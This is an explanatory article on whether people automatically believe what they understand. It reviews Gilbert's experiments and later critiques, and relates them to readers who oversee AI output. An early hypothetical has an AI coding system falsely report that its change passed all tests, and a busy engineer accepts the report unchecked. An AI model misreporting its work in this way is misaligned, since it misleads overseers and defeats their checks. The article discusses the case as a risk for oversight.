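# Do people automatically believe what they understand? The evidence, and what it means for AI persuasion and oversight

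## What it means to accept a claim by understanding it

Automatic belief is the idea, disputed in psychology and the philosophy of mind, that a person cannot understand a statement without also taking it to be true, if only for a moment. Most people would say instead that a listener first understands a statement, then weighs it, and only then believes it, disbelieves it or leaves the matter open. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, the psychologists Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) challenged this common-sense view with three experiments. They called it Cartesian, after René Descartes, and their alternative Spinozan, after Baruch Spinoza, and both names are still used. On the Spinozan model, understanding a statement includes accepting it, and rejecting it is a later step that takes effort and can fail.

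The dispute matters in practice because people now read large amounts of text from AI systems, and some of them have the job of checking it for errors. If understanding a false sentence means accepting it, a checker who runs out of time before evaluating it will be left believing it, when we would ordinarily expect them to be undecided.

### Comprehending, entertaining, accepting, believing

One sentence in Gilbert's first experiment was "A twyrin is a doctor." "Twyrin" is a nonsense word, which Gilbert and colleagues used so that nobody could judge the sentence from prior knowledge. The participants thought the word was a noun in Hopi, a Native American language.

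Comprehending the sentence means understanding that it says "twyrin" means a doctor, whether or not one believes it. Entertaining it means keeping it in mind and considering it, for example by wondering whether a twyrin is a doctor or a dentist. People usually talk about entertaining an idea as if it were neutral, and much of the dispute is about whether they can entertain an idea neutrally.

Gilbert and colleagues use "acceptance" to mean that a sentence is "represented in the mind as true". Acceptance may last only a fraction of a second, and it doesn't require a decision.

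Belief is a fuller state, in which a person holds a statement true and can use it in reasoning and action. A traveller who believes that a twyrin is a doctor will ask for one when she falls ill, and will infer that twyrins know something about fevers. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe the state by this role. Evidence typically causes a belief, the believer takes its content as given when she deliberates, and she tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if it were true. Belief does not require conscious attention. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people believe many things they are not thinking about, such as that they have heads.

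A listener can therefore accept a claim without believing it. They might accept the twyrin sentence for half a second, then reject it and never act on it. The philosopher Mandelbaum (2013), however, uses "acceptance" and "belief" interchangeably in *Thinking is Believing*, and admits that this usage is controversial.

Philosophers also use "acceptance" in a sense that is close to the reverse of Gilbert's. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the classical definition, which is taking a proposition as a premise in practical deliberation and action. A defence lawyer may choose to accept in this sense that her client is innocent while privately doubting it, whereas acceptance in Gilbert's sense happens automatically, before any choice.

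### Two ways to run a library

Gilbert and colleagues explain the two models by comparing the mind to a library. They start from an assumption they attribute to both philosophers, that people mark an idea once they have judged it, because otherwise they would have to judge it again each time they used it. The two models differ in the system of marks.

Suppose a librarian has a few million books, nearly all of them nonfiction, and wants to be able to tell which are fiction by glancing at the spine. She could put a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on every work of nonfiction. She would have to tag the whole collection, but she would know that nobody had read the untagged books yet. Or she could tag only the fiction, which would be far less work. But then a missing tag would mean nonfiction, so a novel that arrived this morning would look the same as a history book she had read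 and checked.

The library with two colours of tag represents the Cartesian mind, in which an idea can be understood but not yet judged, like a book without a tag. Lin explains in *Affirmation, Judgment, and Epistemic Theodicy in Descartes and Spinoza* that Descartes assigned these steps to two faculties: the intellect supplies an idea, and the will affirms it, denies it or suspends judgment. Merely having a false idea is therefore not an error. The library that tags only fiction represents the Spinozan mind. It has no way to mark a book whose type is unknown, and in the same way, an idea that someone has just understood seems to her no different from one that she has examined and found true.

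Suppose a visitor outside the window asks the librarian about a book she dealt with long ago, such as Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents*, which is Gilbert's example. She would answer "nonfiction" under either tagging system, so the visitor can't learn from her answer which one she uses. To find out, he has to add a new book to the shelves, such as *War of the Worlds*, and keep her from reading it before he asks about it.

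| The book | Answer if she tags everything (Cartesian) | Answer if she tags only fiction (Spinozan) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction, already read | "Nonfiction" | "Nonfiction" |
| Fiction, already read | "Fiction" | "Fiction" |
| Nonfiction, not yet read | "I don't know" | "Nonfiction" (right, by luck) |
| Fiction, not yet read | "I don't know" | "Nonfiction" (wrong) |

The two systems differ only for unread books, and the only error is that the Spinozan system treats an unread false book as true. This is why experiments on automatic belief nearly always involve some kind of interruption. A participant reads "A twyrin is a doctor", then sees the word "false", and just then has to press a button in response to a tone. If her mind works in the Cartesian way, the distraction may leave her without a verdict, and it should do so equally often whether the word was "false" or "true". If it works in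 the Spinozan way, the distraction should cause errors only for false sentences, because a true sentence needs no tag, while a false one left untagged is treated as true. Gilbert and colleagues predicted this asymmetry and reported finding it.

The prediction depends on a claim about effort as well as a claim about order. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's account of the Cartesian theory, accepting and rejecting a statement are both controlled acts that draw on similar or identical processes, so anything that hampers one should hamper the other. On the Spinozan theory, acceptance is automatic and effortless, and can happen even when a person is not attending to the statement. Rejection is optional, proceeds one item at a time, and uses attention and working memory. A second task or a shortage of time, which psychologists call cognitive load, should therefore interfere with disbelief but not with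 belief.

This sounds much less odd as an account of sight than as an account of sentences, and Gilbert and colleagues draw on the comparison. A driver who sees a dachshund lying in the road swerves before reasoning about whether it is really there. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, and viewers have to deliberately reject what they see. If the system that handles speech evolved from the one that handles perception, they suggest, people may at first believe what they are told just as they believe what they see. Marking only the falsehoods also saves effort if most of what people hear is true, though it makes them err towards belief.

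In *Spinoza's Dynamic Theory of Mind in the 21st Century*, Steinberg (2022) concludes, with heavy qualifications, that the historical Spinoza held the view now named after him. Spinoza wrote that a mind that perceived only a winged horse would regard the horse as present, but he explained doubt and disbelief by the influence of other ideas, which must be stronger than the original idea to produce disbelief. Lin disagrees, and takes Spinoza's "affirmation" to be a technical notion unrelated to ordinary belief.

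### Three strengths of the thesis

People judge or remember statements as true more often than they should. Psychologists call this truth bias, a term that describes the tendency but does not explain it. At least three claims of widely varying strength would explain the bias, so its existence alone does not show that belief is automatic.

The boldest version of the claim is that everyone is compelled to accept whatever they understand, no matter what they know about the speaker or how hard they try not to accept it. Gilbert and colleagues point out that, if this is so, a person listening to a propagandist can't protect herself by marking everything false at first and then re-marking the few parts that turn out to be true. Mandelbaum defends this version as a law of human psychology, though he allows that the resulting belief may fall well short of certainty.

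A more modest claim is that people accept what they understand by default but can change that default. Gilbert and colleagues also consider this possibility, describing it as a "flexible, heuristic assumption" that people might draw from experience, since most of what they hear is true. A library that stocks mainly novels could sensibly tag its nonfiction instead and leave the fiction untagged. An interrupted librarian would then make the opposite mistake, taking true books for false. The social scientist Timothy Levine holds a view of this kind, which he calls truth-default theory. He writes in IAI's *When to believe lies* that people tend to believe others unless something actively triggers suspicion or doubt. *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes* (Street and Kingstone, 2016) classes Levine's position as a "weaker defaulting claim" that is consistent with the Spinozan account.

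Street and Kingstone themselves defend a still weaker view, the informed Cartesian account, which isn't really a claim about acceptance. On this account, a distracted participant is simply undecided. If the experiment offers only "true" and "false" as answers, she has to guess, and she guesses from what she knows about the situation, which is usually that most people tell the truth most of the time. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, had already objected that the evidence for Spinoza's view came from studies with only those two answers. If guessing fully explains the surplus of "true" answers, the surplus should disappear when participants can also answer "unsure". It should become a surplus of "false" answers wherever people expect lies, as police officers tend to when they judge suspects' statements.

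All three claims can explain why a participant who read "A twyrin is a doctor", and was distracted just as the word "false" appeared, later pressed "true". If acceptance is compulsory, she marked the sentence true in her mind as soon as she understood it, and no warning could have stopped her. If acceptance is a default that people can change, she marked it true because nothing had put her on guard, and a warning might have helped. If she was only leaning towards "true" because she was unsure, she had not marked the sentence either way, and a third button would have shown this.

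### From understanding a claim to acting on it

If the Spinozan model is right, and some assumptions about how people encounter AI-generated text also hold, there is an argument for worrying about its effect on readers in general. The argument applies in particular to overseers, the people who check an AI system's output or conduct.

1. Understanding a claim includes accepting it.
2. Undoing the acceptance takes time, attention and a reason.
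3. Fluent AI text reaches readers in amounts and conditions in which time, attention and reasons for doubt run short.
4. Acceptance that nobody undoes persists and guides decisions.

Therefore, readers and overseers will act on false claims that they never judged.

Suppose an engineer supervises an AI system that writes software, and the system falsely reports that a change has passed all its tests. She reads the report and understands it, so by premise 1 she has accepted it. To reject it, she would have to open the test log, and she would need a reason to open it (premise 2). But she has forty such reports in her queue, all clear and well written, and nothing about this one looks wrong (premise 3). So she continues to accept it, and two days later she tells a customer that the release is fully tested (premise 4).

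No one persuades her in this story. She doesn't weigh evidence and find it convincing, or decide to trust the system. The conclusion therefore differs from the more familiar worry that AI systems will argue people into false beliefs, and from the worry that people will examine AI output and judge it badly. Here she accepts the claim because she never judges it. Premise 2 lists a reason to check alongside time and attention because an engineer with a free afternoon but no suspicion would also have left the log closed. Premise 4 is needed to get from acceptance, which may last only an instant, to belief in the full sense, which she still holds two days later when the customer calls.

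How much the argument proves depends on which of the three claims is true. If acceptance is compulsory, warning the engineer beforehand that the system makes mistakes cannot stop her from accepting the report, though it may give her a reason to undo that acceptance afterwards. If acceptance is a default, the warning could prevent it, and premise 1 needs the proviso "unless something has put the reader on guard". If people merely lean towards "true" when they are unsure, premise 1 is false and she has no acceptance to undo. She might still approve the false report, however, if her screen offers only "approve" and "reject" and she has to guess.

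## The experiments behind the claim

The first premise of that argument, that understanding a claim includes accepting it, rests mainly on six experiments. Gilbert published three of them with two co-authors in 1990 and three more in 1993. He set out the theory at length in a 1991 essay, *How mental systems believe*. In all six experiments, the researchers tried to catch people after they had understood a statement and before they could reject it.

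### Invented Hopi words

For the study that included the twyrin sentence, Gilbert and colleagues recruited 35 female students at the University of Texas. They told the students that they would be learning words as a traveller does, by guessing from context and sometimes finding out later whether the guess was right. A computer showed 28 sentences for eight seconds each. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds, or nothing appeared.

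On some trials a tone sounded 750 milliseconds after the word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. The experimenter hid the purpose of this interruption by saying that response speed might be related to language ability.

The computer then turned 12 of the sentences into questions ("Is a twyrin a doctor?") and mixed in nine questions about sentences she had never seen. She could answer "true", "false", "never seen", or "no information", which meant that she had seen the sentence but never learned whether it was true.

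| Sentence | Called true | Called false | Any other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, not interrupted | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True, interrupted | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False, not interrupted | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| False, interrupted | 33% | 35% | 32% |

Interruption barely changed the share of correct answers on true sentences, but it cut correct answers on false ones from 55% to 35%. The Spinozan model predicts this asymmetry, and a gap this large between true and false sentences would come up by chance about 3% of the time (p = .028). Gilbert and colleagues thought the lack of change on true sentences was just as important, because a rise in correct answers there might have meant that the tone made students more likely to press "true" for any sentence.

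However, only 12 of the 20 percentage points lost went to "true". The other 8 or so probably went mostly to "no information", which is roughly the answer the Cartesian account predicts for a statement people haven't yet assessed.

The rise from 21% to 33% in false sentences taken for true matters most to the theory, and it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = .067). Each student had only two interrupted sentences of each kind. After Gilbert and colleagues dropped two students who had failed to respond to a tone, 33 students remained, who gave 66 answers about interrupted false sentences. The 12-point rise is therefore about eight answers.

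When the tone sounded, the students took 577 milliseconds to press the button after the word "false" and 537 after "true", a further hint that rejecting a sentence may have taken more effort than confirming one. This difference also narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058).

### Could the students have been guessing?

Suppose the tone made a student forget which word had followed the sentence, and that she tends to guess "true" when she forgets. Those guesses would usually be right for true sentences, so her score on them would hardly change, but her score on false sentences would fall. The results would look much like those in the table even if no student had believed a sentence merely by understanding it.

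Gilbert and colleagues addressed this problem in two ways. First, they found that the tone had not kept some sentences out of memory altogether, since students mistook 9% of the interrupted sentences for new ones, compared with 8% of the others. Second, they found that students did not lean towards "true" when a sentence was new to them. Students called 8% of the new sentences false and 3% true (p = .028).

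This rules out the idea that students forgot whole sentences and then guessed "true". The numbers are small, at roughly 24 answers against 9, but the larger weakness is that a new sentence is a poor stand-in for the case that matters, in which a student clearly remembers "A twyrin is a doctor" and has forgotten only the word that came after it. A student who has never seen a sentence may well suspect that it is a trick, and so may guess differently.

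Gilbert and colleagues thought this second possibility was more reasonable, and they used response times to answer it. They argued that people who are unsure usually hesitate, so students who were guessing should have been slow. Instead, students took an average of 4.2 seconds to call an interrupted sentence true or false, and 4.9 seconds for an uninterrupted one. When they wrongly called a false sentence true, they took 3.4 seconds with an interruption and 4.0 seconds without one.

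This reply assumes that guessing is slow. But a student who knows at once that she has no idea may guess immediately, while one who half remembers the word may search her memory for several seconds. The times for the crucial error also come from very few answers, about 22 for interrupted sentences and 28 for the rest, so they could easily fail to show a real difference. The response times are weak evidence against guessing, but they can't rule it out.

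The four buttons don't settle it either. They gave students more choice than the plain "true" or "false" that Street and Richardson object to, but none of them meant "I saw a verdict and I've forgotten it", so a student who had forgotten had to give an inaccurate answer.

### Smiling men, and a warning in advance

Gilbert and colleagues tested in their second study whether acceptance is only a habit that people can drop. If it is, people who know in advance that something is false should be able to mark it false from the start, and interrupting them should not interfere with this.

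Twenty women watched videotapes of 16 smiling men. The cover story was that the experimenters had made half of the men happy and half sad, and had then asked them all to smile. Gilbert and colleagues treated a smile as asserting "I am happy". The word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen, sometimes before the face and sometimes after it, to confirm or deny that assertion. On four of the trials the women also had to say whether a tone was high or low. Later they saw eight of the faces again and judged whether each man's happiness had been true or false.

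Participants correctly identified 65% of the false smiles when there was no tone and 35% when there was one. For true smiles, the figures were 60% and 65%. Whether the word "false" came before or after the face made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to avoid accepting what they comprehend.

That conclusion is far stronger than the data behind it. After exclusions there were 18 women, and each saw one interrupted false face with the warning first and one with the warning last, so the comparison rests on 18 answers in each condition. The study could have missed a fairly large benefit from an early warning. Yet this is the comparison that tests whether acceptance is compulsory or a default that people can change.

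Street and Kingstone point out that the women had only two possible answers, so getting 35% of the interrupted false smiles right meant calling about 65% of them true. The women also called 65% of the interrupted true smiles true, so after an interruption they answered "true" equally often whichever word they had seen. A Spinozan can say that the tone stopped them from tagging the false smiles, which then looked just like the true ones. But the figures would be the same if the women had forgotten the word and guessed "true" about two times in three.

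Gilbert and colleagues considered one reason for such a lean, that the smiles might have looked sincere. They asked two judges who did not know the purpose to rate the faces from 1 (very insincere) to 9 (very sincere). The average was 4.9, so the faces themselves gave little reason to guess "true". The women may still have expected most smiles to be sincere.

### Reading about glarks

The third study dropped the interruption and tested whether just reading a false sentence was enough to make people believe it. Thirty students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, seeing each fact three times. The computer then showed them true sentences ("Glarks have white fur") and false ones ("Glarks have brown fur"). Before each sentence, they were told either to judge whether it was true or only to read it as fast as possible. A fake eye-tracker discouraged them from skipping the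 reading.

Gilbert and colleagues showed many of the sentences twice, about ten seconds apart, to see how speed-reading a sentence affected a later judgment of it. Students judged false sentences correctly 83.1% of the time when they had not seen them before, and 75.5% of the time when they had just speed-read them. For true sentences, speed-reading raised accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%. Both changes are toward judging sentences true, and the pattern is statistically significant (p < .05).

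Students who had judged a false sentence the first time, rather than speed-reading it, did better on it the second time. So the harm came from reading a falsehood without judging it, not from seeing it twice.

The students seem to have refrained from judging sentences when they were told only to read them, because they took 1.3 seconds to read a sentence and 1.9 seconds to judge one. They also read true and false sentences equally fast, but took about a tenth of a second longer to judge false ones than true ones.

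This is in some ways the best of the three studies. It doesn't rely on a tone, and the students had real knowledge, though only a few minutes old, that contradicted what they read. It is also harder to argue that they had merely forgotten a label, because the false sentences never had one. But the study can't rule out familiarity as an explanation. "Glarks have brown fur" would have felt familiar to students ten seconds after they read it, and they might have taken that feeling as a sign that it was one of the facts about glarks they had learned earlier in the session. Gilbert and colleagues noted the resemblance to earlier findings that repeated statements seem truer, but replied that in their study repetition had this effect only when students had no chance to judge the statement on first reading.

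The effect is also modest. Students who had speed-read a false sentence still rejected it three times out of four. If comprehension did create a record of the sentence as true, the students usually relied on what they already knew about glarks instead.

Gilbert and colleagues found further support in older research. People are generally quicker to verify true affirmative sentences than false ones. Clark and Chase had explained this in the 1970s with a model in which a "truth index" starts out at true and changes only when the reader finds a mismatch. Distracted people are also easier to persuade. Both findings fit the Spinozan account but can also be explained without it. Readers may take longer to find a mismatch than a match without believing the sentence in the meantime, and distracted listeners may fail to think of counterarguments.

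### Sentencing a robber on false details

In the experiments described so far, participants only answered questions about what was true. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), participants also made decisions.

In the first of these experiments, 35 participants played a trial judge and read reports of two robberies, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other less serious. Strings of digits also crawled across the screen, and half of the participants had to look out for the number 5 while they read the false statements. Everyone then recommended a prison term of between 0 and 20 years for each robber. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) describes the design, and Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky,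 gives the average prison terms.

| | False details made the crime look worse | False details made the crime look less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for digits | About 11 years | 5.83 years |
| Not searching | 7.03 years | 6.03 years |

The red statements changed the prison sentence by about one year among participants who could give the reports their full attention, and by about five years among those who were also searching for the number 5. The five-year difference is a very large effect by the standards of psychology.

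Nearly all of the extra difference comes from the statements that made the crime look worse. When the false details were excuses, distracted participants gave an average sentence of 5.83 years, almost the same as the 6.03 years given by undistracted participants, although Mandelbaum and Ballarini cite the excuses as having shortened sentences under distraction. On the Spinozan model, distraction should make people believe false excuses just as it makes them believe false accusations. Distraction may also have made participants harsher in general, which would have hidden the effect of the excuses, but these four averages can't show whether it did.

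We can learn more about belief from the prison sentences participants choose than from a memory test. In a memory test, participants have to say which label a statement had. If they don't know, they have to guess, and a guess looks the same as a belief. When they choose a prison sentence, nobody asks them about labels, and they have every reason to ignore whatever they think is false. If a red statement about a gun adds four years to the sentence, they are reasoning from it as they would from something they believed. Mandelbaum and Ballarini make this point when they argue that the error carries over from memory into reasoning in general.

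Decisions are ambiguous evidence too, though. The participant might have marked the statement false as she read it, then remembered the gun but not the colour of the ink when she chose a prison term. In that case she believed in the gun when she decided, but she didn't come to believe in it by understanding the statement. Or she might have known the gun was invented and still felt angrier at the robber because she had read about it. The prison terms show that false details influenced her, which is worrying in a judge, but they don't show when she accepted those details, or whether she accepted them at all.

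The participants also took a memory test. As in the Hopi study, distraction led them to misremember more false statements as true but did not affect their memory for true statements. The asymmetry is much weaker evidence here, because participants did the digit search only during the false statements. They read the true statements without distraction, so their memory for those statements shouldn't suffer under either model.

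Pantazi and colleagues corrected this in a French version adapted from the original materials. An actor and an actress took turns reading the reports aloud, one giving the true statements and the other the false ones, while the distracted participants counted forms of the verb *avoir* ("to have"). With 74 participants, more than twice the original number, the false details again influenced judgments of the criminals, but as much without distraction as with it. In both groups, judgments of the criminal whose crime the false details made seem worse differed from judgments of the one whose crime they excused by about half a standard deviation. A second experiment, which returned to printed text and followed the original closely, found the same.

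Pantazi and colleagues take this to mean that the truth bias is even stronger than Gilbert thought, since people fall for statements labelled false even when nothing distracts them. But the result is also a problem for his explanation, which says that distraction stops people from rejecting falsehoods. If they fail just as often without distraction, there must be another cause, perhaps that they lose track of which statements were false.

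The last of the 1993 experiments replaced the second task with time pressure. Participants read false information about a college student and then said how much they liked the student. According to Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, those who had to hurry believed the false information and let it affect their judgment. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to searching for digits. Time pressure is also closer to what an engineer with forty reports in her queue faces. But a liking rating is weaker evidence of belief than a prison sentence, since a rumour can make people like someone less even if they don't believe it.

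### Taken at face value

If we accept the original interpretation of all six experiments, they support the first two premises of the argument about overseers. Busy or hurried people treat statements as true even when those statements are labeled false, and go on to use them in decisions. The engineer is in a worse position than any of these participants, because the false sentences in her reports aren't labeled.

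The results fall well short of establishing that reading. The three studies from 1990 had a total of 85 participants before exclusions, all students at one university, and several key comparisons depend on one or two answers per person. Small studies can detect only large effects, and they tend to exaggerate the size of the effects they find. The same asymmetry appeared with words, faces and crime reports, which would not often happen by chance alone, but this repetition is weaker evidence if every version shares the same flaw.

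Nearly all of these experiments used statements that participants had no independent way of judging. Gilbert and colleagues chose nonsense words for that reason. But most readers know something about most of what they read, and *You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) argues that such knowledge lets them check a statement quickly and efficiently. The glark study partly addresses this objection, though its participants had learned the relevant facts only minutes earlier. Learning that a twyrin is *not* a doctor also tells a participant very little, since it leaves every other occupation open. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found that the effect depends on how informative a statement is when it is false.

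Timing is also a problem, because acceptance may last only an instant and none of the experiments measured that instant. They measured answers and decisions made seconds or minutes later, and the researchers inferred from the mistakes what had happened during reading. That inference is only as strong as the evidence against other explanations for the mistakes. Forgetting is one possible explanation, since participants had no button for "I don't remember".

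## Whether the results show belief or guessing

Mandelbaum has called uneven memory for truths and falsehoods "the quintessential anti-Cartesian experimental paradigm" (quoted in Street and Kingstone's critique). The evidence from such studies is much weaker if participants guessed "true" when they had forgotten whether a statement was labelled true or false. Some researchers have since let participants say that they don't know. Others have used a statistical model to estimate how often people remember a label and how often they guess it.

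### Adding an "unsure" button

Street and Richardson studied the first moments of a judgment. Participants pressed a button to answer as soon as each item began, then updated their answer whenever they changed their minds. When they could choose only between "true" and "false", they leaned towards "true" at the start, as Gilbert's theory predicts. When they could also answer "unsure", this early lean disappeared.

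On the Spinozan model, the extra button should make no difference, because someone who has accepted a statement and not yet rejected it doesn't feel undecided.

An anonymous reviewer suggested that the theory could still be right. Nobody had distracted these participants, so slower and more careful thinking might have affected their first responses. Street and Kingstone doubted that the original theory allowed for this, but they tested the idea using Gilbert's own method.

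The participants, students at a Canadian university, watched silent eight-second clips of people talking about someone they had supposedly met on holiday. Half of the speakers were lying. After each clip the word "Truth" or "Lie" appeared for three seconds, and on 8 of the 20 trials a tone interrupted the student, as in Gilbert's studies. The students later saw a still photograph of each speaker and had to recall which word had followed the clip. Of the students, 42 could answer only "truth" or "lie", while another 39 could also answer "unsure".

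| Share of "truth" among all "truth" and "lie" answers | No tone | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers | 47% | 56% |
| "Unsure" also possible | 48% | 51% |

When students could choose between two answers, the tone shifted them towards "truth" by nine percentage points, much as Gilbert would have expected. When they had three, the shift was only three points and could easily have been chance (p = .40). The tone's effect differed significantly between the two groups (p = .019). Adding the third answer reduced the share of "truth" answers but not of "lie" answers, which makes sense if some of the "truth" answers in the two-answer group were guesses.

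The result is less decisive than it sounds. Only 10% of answers were "unsure", and Street and Kingstone excluded these from the percentages, so a few dozen answers account for the difference. Each student saw only eight interrupted clips, so a small lean towards "truth" could have gone undetected.

Street and Kingstone take the result as support for their informed Cartesian account, in which undecided people make an informed guess. They also cite several studies in which the lean reversed when people had reason to expect lies. If the lean were a fixed feature of the mind, it shouldn't change with people's expectations.

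A defender of automatic belief might reply that people can feel unsure and still have unconsciously accepted what they saw. Street and Kingstone answer that Gilbert's evidence also consists of deliberate button presses, so if button presses can't reveal hidden acceptance, his experiments didn't reveal it either. This is a fair answer, but it only removes a reason to believe in automatic acceptance and doesn't show that acceptance never happened.

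### Separating memory from guesses

An "unsure" button won't remove all guessing, because some people who have forgotten will guess instead of pressing it. A multinomial processing tree model doesn't need participants to report their uncertainty. It treats each answer as the end of a path through a tree, where each branch is a step such as recognising a statement or guessing its label, and estimates how often people take each branch.

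*Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) used such a model on claims about invented products, for example "Gaton jam consists of fruits cooked directly without additives." Some claims carried a badge marking them as true or false, a signal psychologists call veracity feedback. Suppose the jam claim had a "false" badge, and a participant sees the claim again in a memory test.

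She recognises it with probability D. If she does, she remembers its badge with probability d, in which case she correctly answers "false". The probability d represents her feedback memory and is the one that matters for the dispute.

If she recognises the claim but can't remember the badge, she has to guess. With probability a_fb she guesses that the claim had a badge ("fb" stands for feedback), and with probability a_true she then guesses that the badge said "true".

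If she doesn't recognise the claim, she guesses that it is old with probability b, that it had a badge with probability g_fb, and that the badge said "true" with probability g_true. The a's and g's describe the same kinds of guess, but people may guess differently when they recognise a claim than when they don't.

So there are two ways for her to call this false claim true, and both involve guessing. The model multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results:

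P("true" | false claim) = D(1 − d) × a_fb × a_true + (1 − D) × b × g_fb × g_true

The formula for calling a true claim false is the same, except that it uses the D and d for true claims and replaces a_true and g_true with 1 − a_true and 1 − g_true.

A participant's answers about new claims make it possible to estimate these numbers. She can't remember a badge on a claim she has never seen, so if she says it had one, she is guessing. The estimates also depend on the assumption that people are as good at spotting new claims as at recognising old claims that had no badge. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the answers.

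Gilbert's study of smiling men can't support this kind of analysis because it gives only two scores for each condition, one for true smiles and one for false smiles. There are at least three unknowns: memory for "true", memory for "false", and people's bias toward guessing one or the other. Many combinations of the three would fit the same two scores.

### Mostly true and mostly false advertisements

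Nadarevic and Bell recruited 208 German speakers online and asked them to imagine that a consumer protection institute had checked a set of advertisements. Participants studied 60 claims. A green badge with a thumbs-up meant a claim was true, a red badge with a thumbs-down meant it was false, and no badge meant nobody had checked it.

One group learned that most of the claims had turned out to be true, and saw 36 green badges and 12 red ones. The other group learned that most were false, and saw the reverse. Both groups also saw 12 unchecked claims. After a questionnaire about advertising, participants took a memory test on the 60 old claims and 30 new ones. They said whether each claim was old or new and, if old, whether it had been "true", "false" or "unchecked". Nadarevic and Bell had registered their hypotheses, sample size and method for choosing the model before collecting data.

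| Estimate | Mostly-true group | Mostly-false group |
|---|---|---|
| D, true claims | .53 | .55 |
| D, false claims | .64 | .47 |
| D, unchecked claims | .52 | .46 |
| d, true claims | .62 | .61 |
| d, false claims | .66 | .57 |
| d, unchecked claims | .26 | .36 |
| b | .25 | .29 |
| a_fb | .57 | .75 |
| a_true | .66 | .26 |
| g_fb | .76 | .77 |
| g_true | .73 | .28 |

Putting these estimates into the formula gives the chance of each mistake.

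| Group and mistake | Recognised the claim, forgot the badge | Did not recognise the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly true: false claim called true | .64 × .34 × .57 × .66 = .082 | .36 × .25 × .76 × .73 = .050 | about 13% |
| Mostly true: true claim called false | .53 × .38 × .57 × .34 = .039 | .47 × .25 × .76 × .27 = .024 | about 6% |
| Mostly false: false claim called true | .47 × .43 × .75 × .26 = .039 | .53 × .29 × .77 × .28 = .033 | about 7% |
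| Mostly false: true claim called false | .55 × .39 × .75 × .74 = .119 | .45 × .29 × .77 × .72 = .072 | about 19% |

People in the mostly-true group take false claims for true twice as often as they take true claims for false, which on its own looks Spinozan. In the mostly-false group, the asymmetry is reversed and even larger, so the same reasoning would imply that people automatically disbelieve what they read.

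The reversal comes from how people guessed. When people in the mostly-true group recognised a claim and guessed that it had carried a badge, they guessed "true" 66% of the time, compared with 26% in the mostly-false group. If both groups had guessed "true" half the time, with every other estimate unchanged, the asymmetries would nearly vanish. Each kind of mistake would happen about 10% of the time in the mostly-true group and between 13% and 14% of the time in the mostly-false group.

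Feedback memory was about equally good for both kinds of badge. The estimates were .62 and .66 in one group and .61 and .57 in the other, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = .32 for the two together). Nadarevic and Bell chose a sample large enough for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of .15, so they could have missed a smaller one. But the Spinozan model predicts better memory for "false" in both groups, and in the mostly-false group the estimate for "false" was slightly lower.

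The experiment is also evidence against the rival theory that people mark whatever they didn't expect, which predicts that participants would remember the rarer badge better. Once participants recognised a claim, they were no better at saying which badge it had when it was the rarer one. They were better at recognising claims with the rarer badge, though, which is why D for false claims is as high as .64 in the mostly-true group.

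### Whether people remember that something was true

The estimates for unchecked claims test the Spinozan model more directly. If people tagged only false claims, they would store claims with a green badge and claims with no badge alike, without a tag, and could not later tell them apart.

But participants could tell confirmed claims from unchecked ones. When participants in the mostly-true group recognised a true claim, they remembered its green badge 62% of the time, but when they recognised an unchecked claim, they remembered that it had no badge only 26% of the time. The figures in the mostly-false group were 61% and 36%. A memory system that marks only falsehoods could not make this distinction, because it would leave both kinds of claim unmarked.

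One could object that participants only remembered a picture of a green thumb, which doesn't require any particular way of storing truth. The instructions told them to memorise the information, and a badge is easier to remember than the lack of one. But anyone who discounts the badge results for this reason also has to discount the Hopi results from Gilbert's first study, because his students may also have just remembered or forgotten a word on a screen.

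An earlier experiment did not use badges. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013), in *Spinoza's error*, presented obscure trivia such as "Manama is the capital of Bahrain" as statements by three people. Hans's statements were always true, Paul's were always false, and Fritz's were true half the time. Some participants knew this before they started, while others saw the same names without this information.

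At the end, everyone had to remember who had said what. Knowing about the speakers helped participants with Paul's statements, as expected under the Spinozan model, since they could mark those as false. But it also helped with Hans's statements, and participants remembered who had said his true statements as well as they did for Paul's false ones. They did much worse with Fritz's statements. Participants probably stored the information that a statement was true and inferred from that that Hans had said it. The names were the same for everyone, so the difference is unlikely to come from one name being easier to remember than another.

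### Distraction and the Hopi words again

Gilbert's argument depends on distraction harming memory for "false" but not for "true", but neither of these experiments distracted anyone. In 2019, Nadarevic and Erdfelder tested for this effect in two experiments, which the psychologist Lisa Fazio describes in the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false*.

In one of them, participants imagined that they were preparing for a quiz show. They read trivia statements, each followed by the word "true", "false" or "uncertain". For half of the participants, a picture appeared along with the word, representing an interruption by their mother or little brother, and they had to identify it as a woman or a boy. The interruptions worsened memory for both "true" and "false". Both the raw scores and the model's estimates showed this, so the result here doesn't depend on accepting the model.

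The other experiment used made-up translations like Gilbert's, such as "A monishna is a star." The raw scores replicated Gilbert's finding that interrupted participants were worse at identifying false translations but no worse at identifying true ones. By the model's estimates, however, interruption damaged memory for "true", had no detectable effect on memory for "false", and made participants more likely to guess "true".

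People can remember "true" less often and still score just as well on true sentences, as a made-up example shows. Suppose participants recognise every sentence, and interruption affects both their memory and their guesses.

| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Remember "true" | 50% | 30% |
| Remember "false" | 30% | 30% |
| When guessing, guess "true" | 30% | 50% |
| When guessing, guess "false" | 40% | 20% |
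| Score on true sentences | .50 + .50 × .30 = 65% | .30 + .70 × .50 = 65% |
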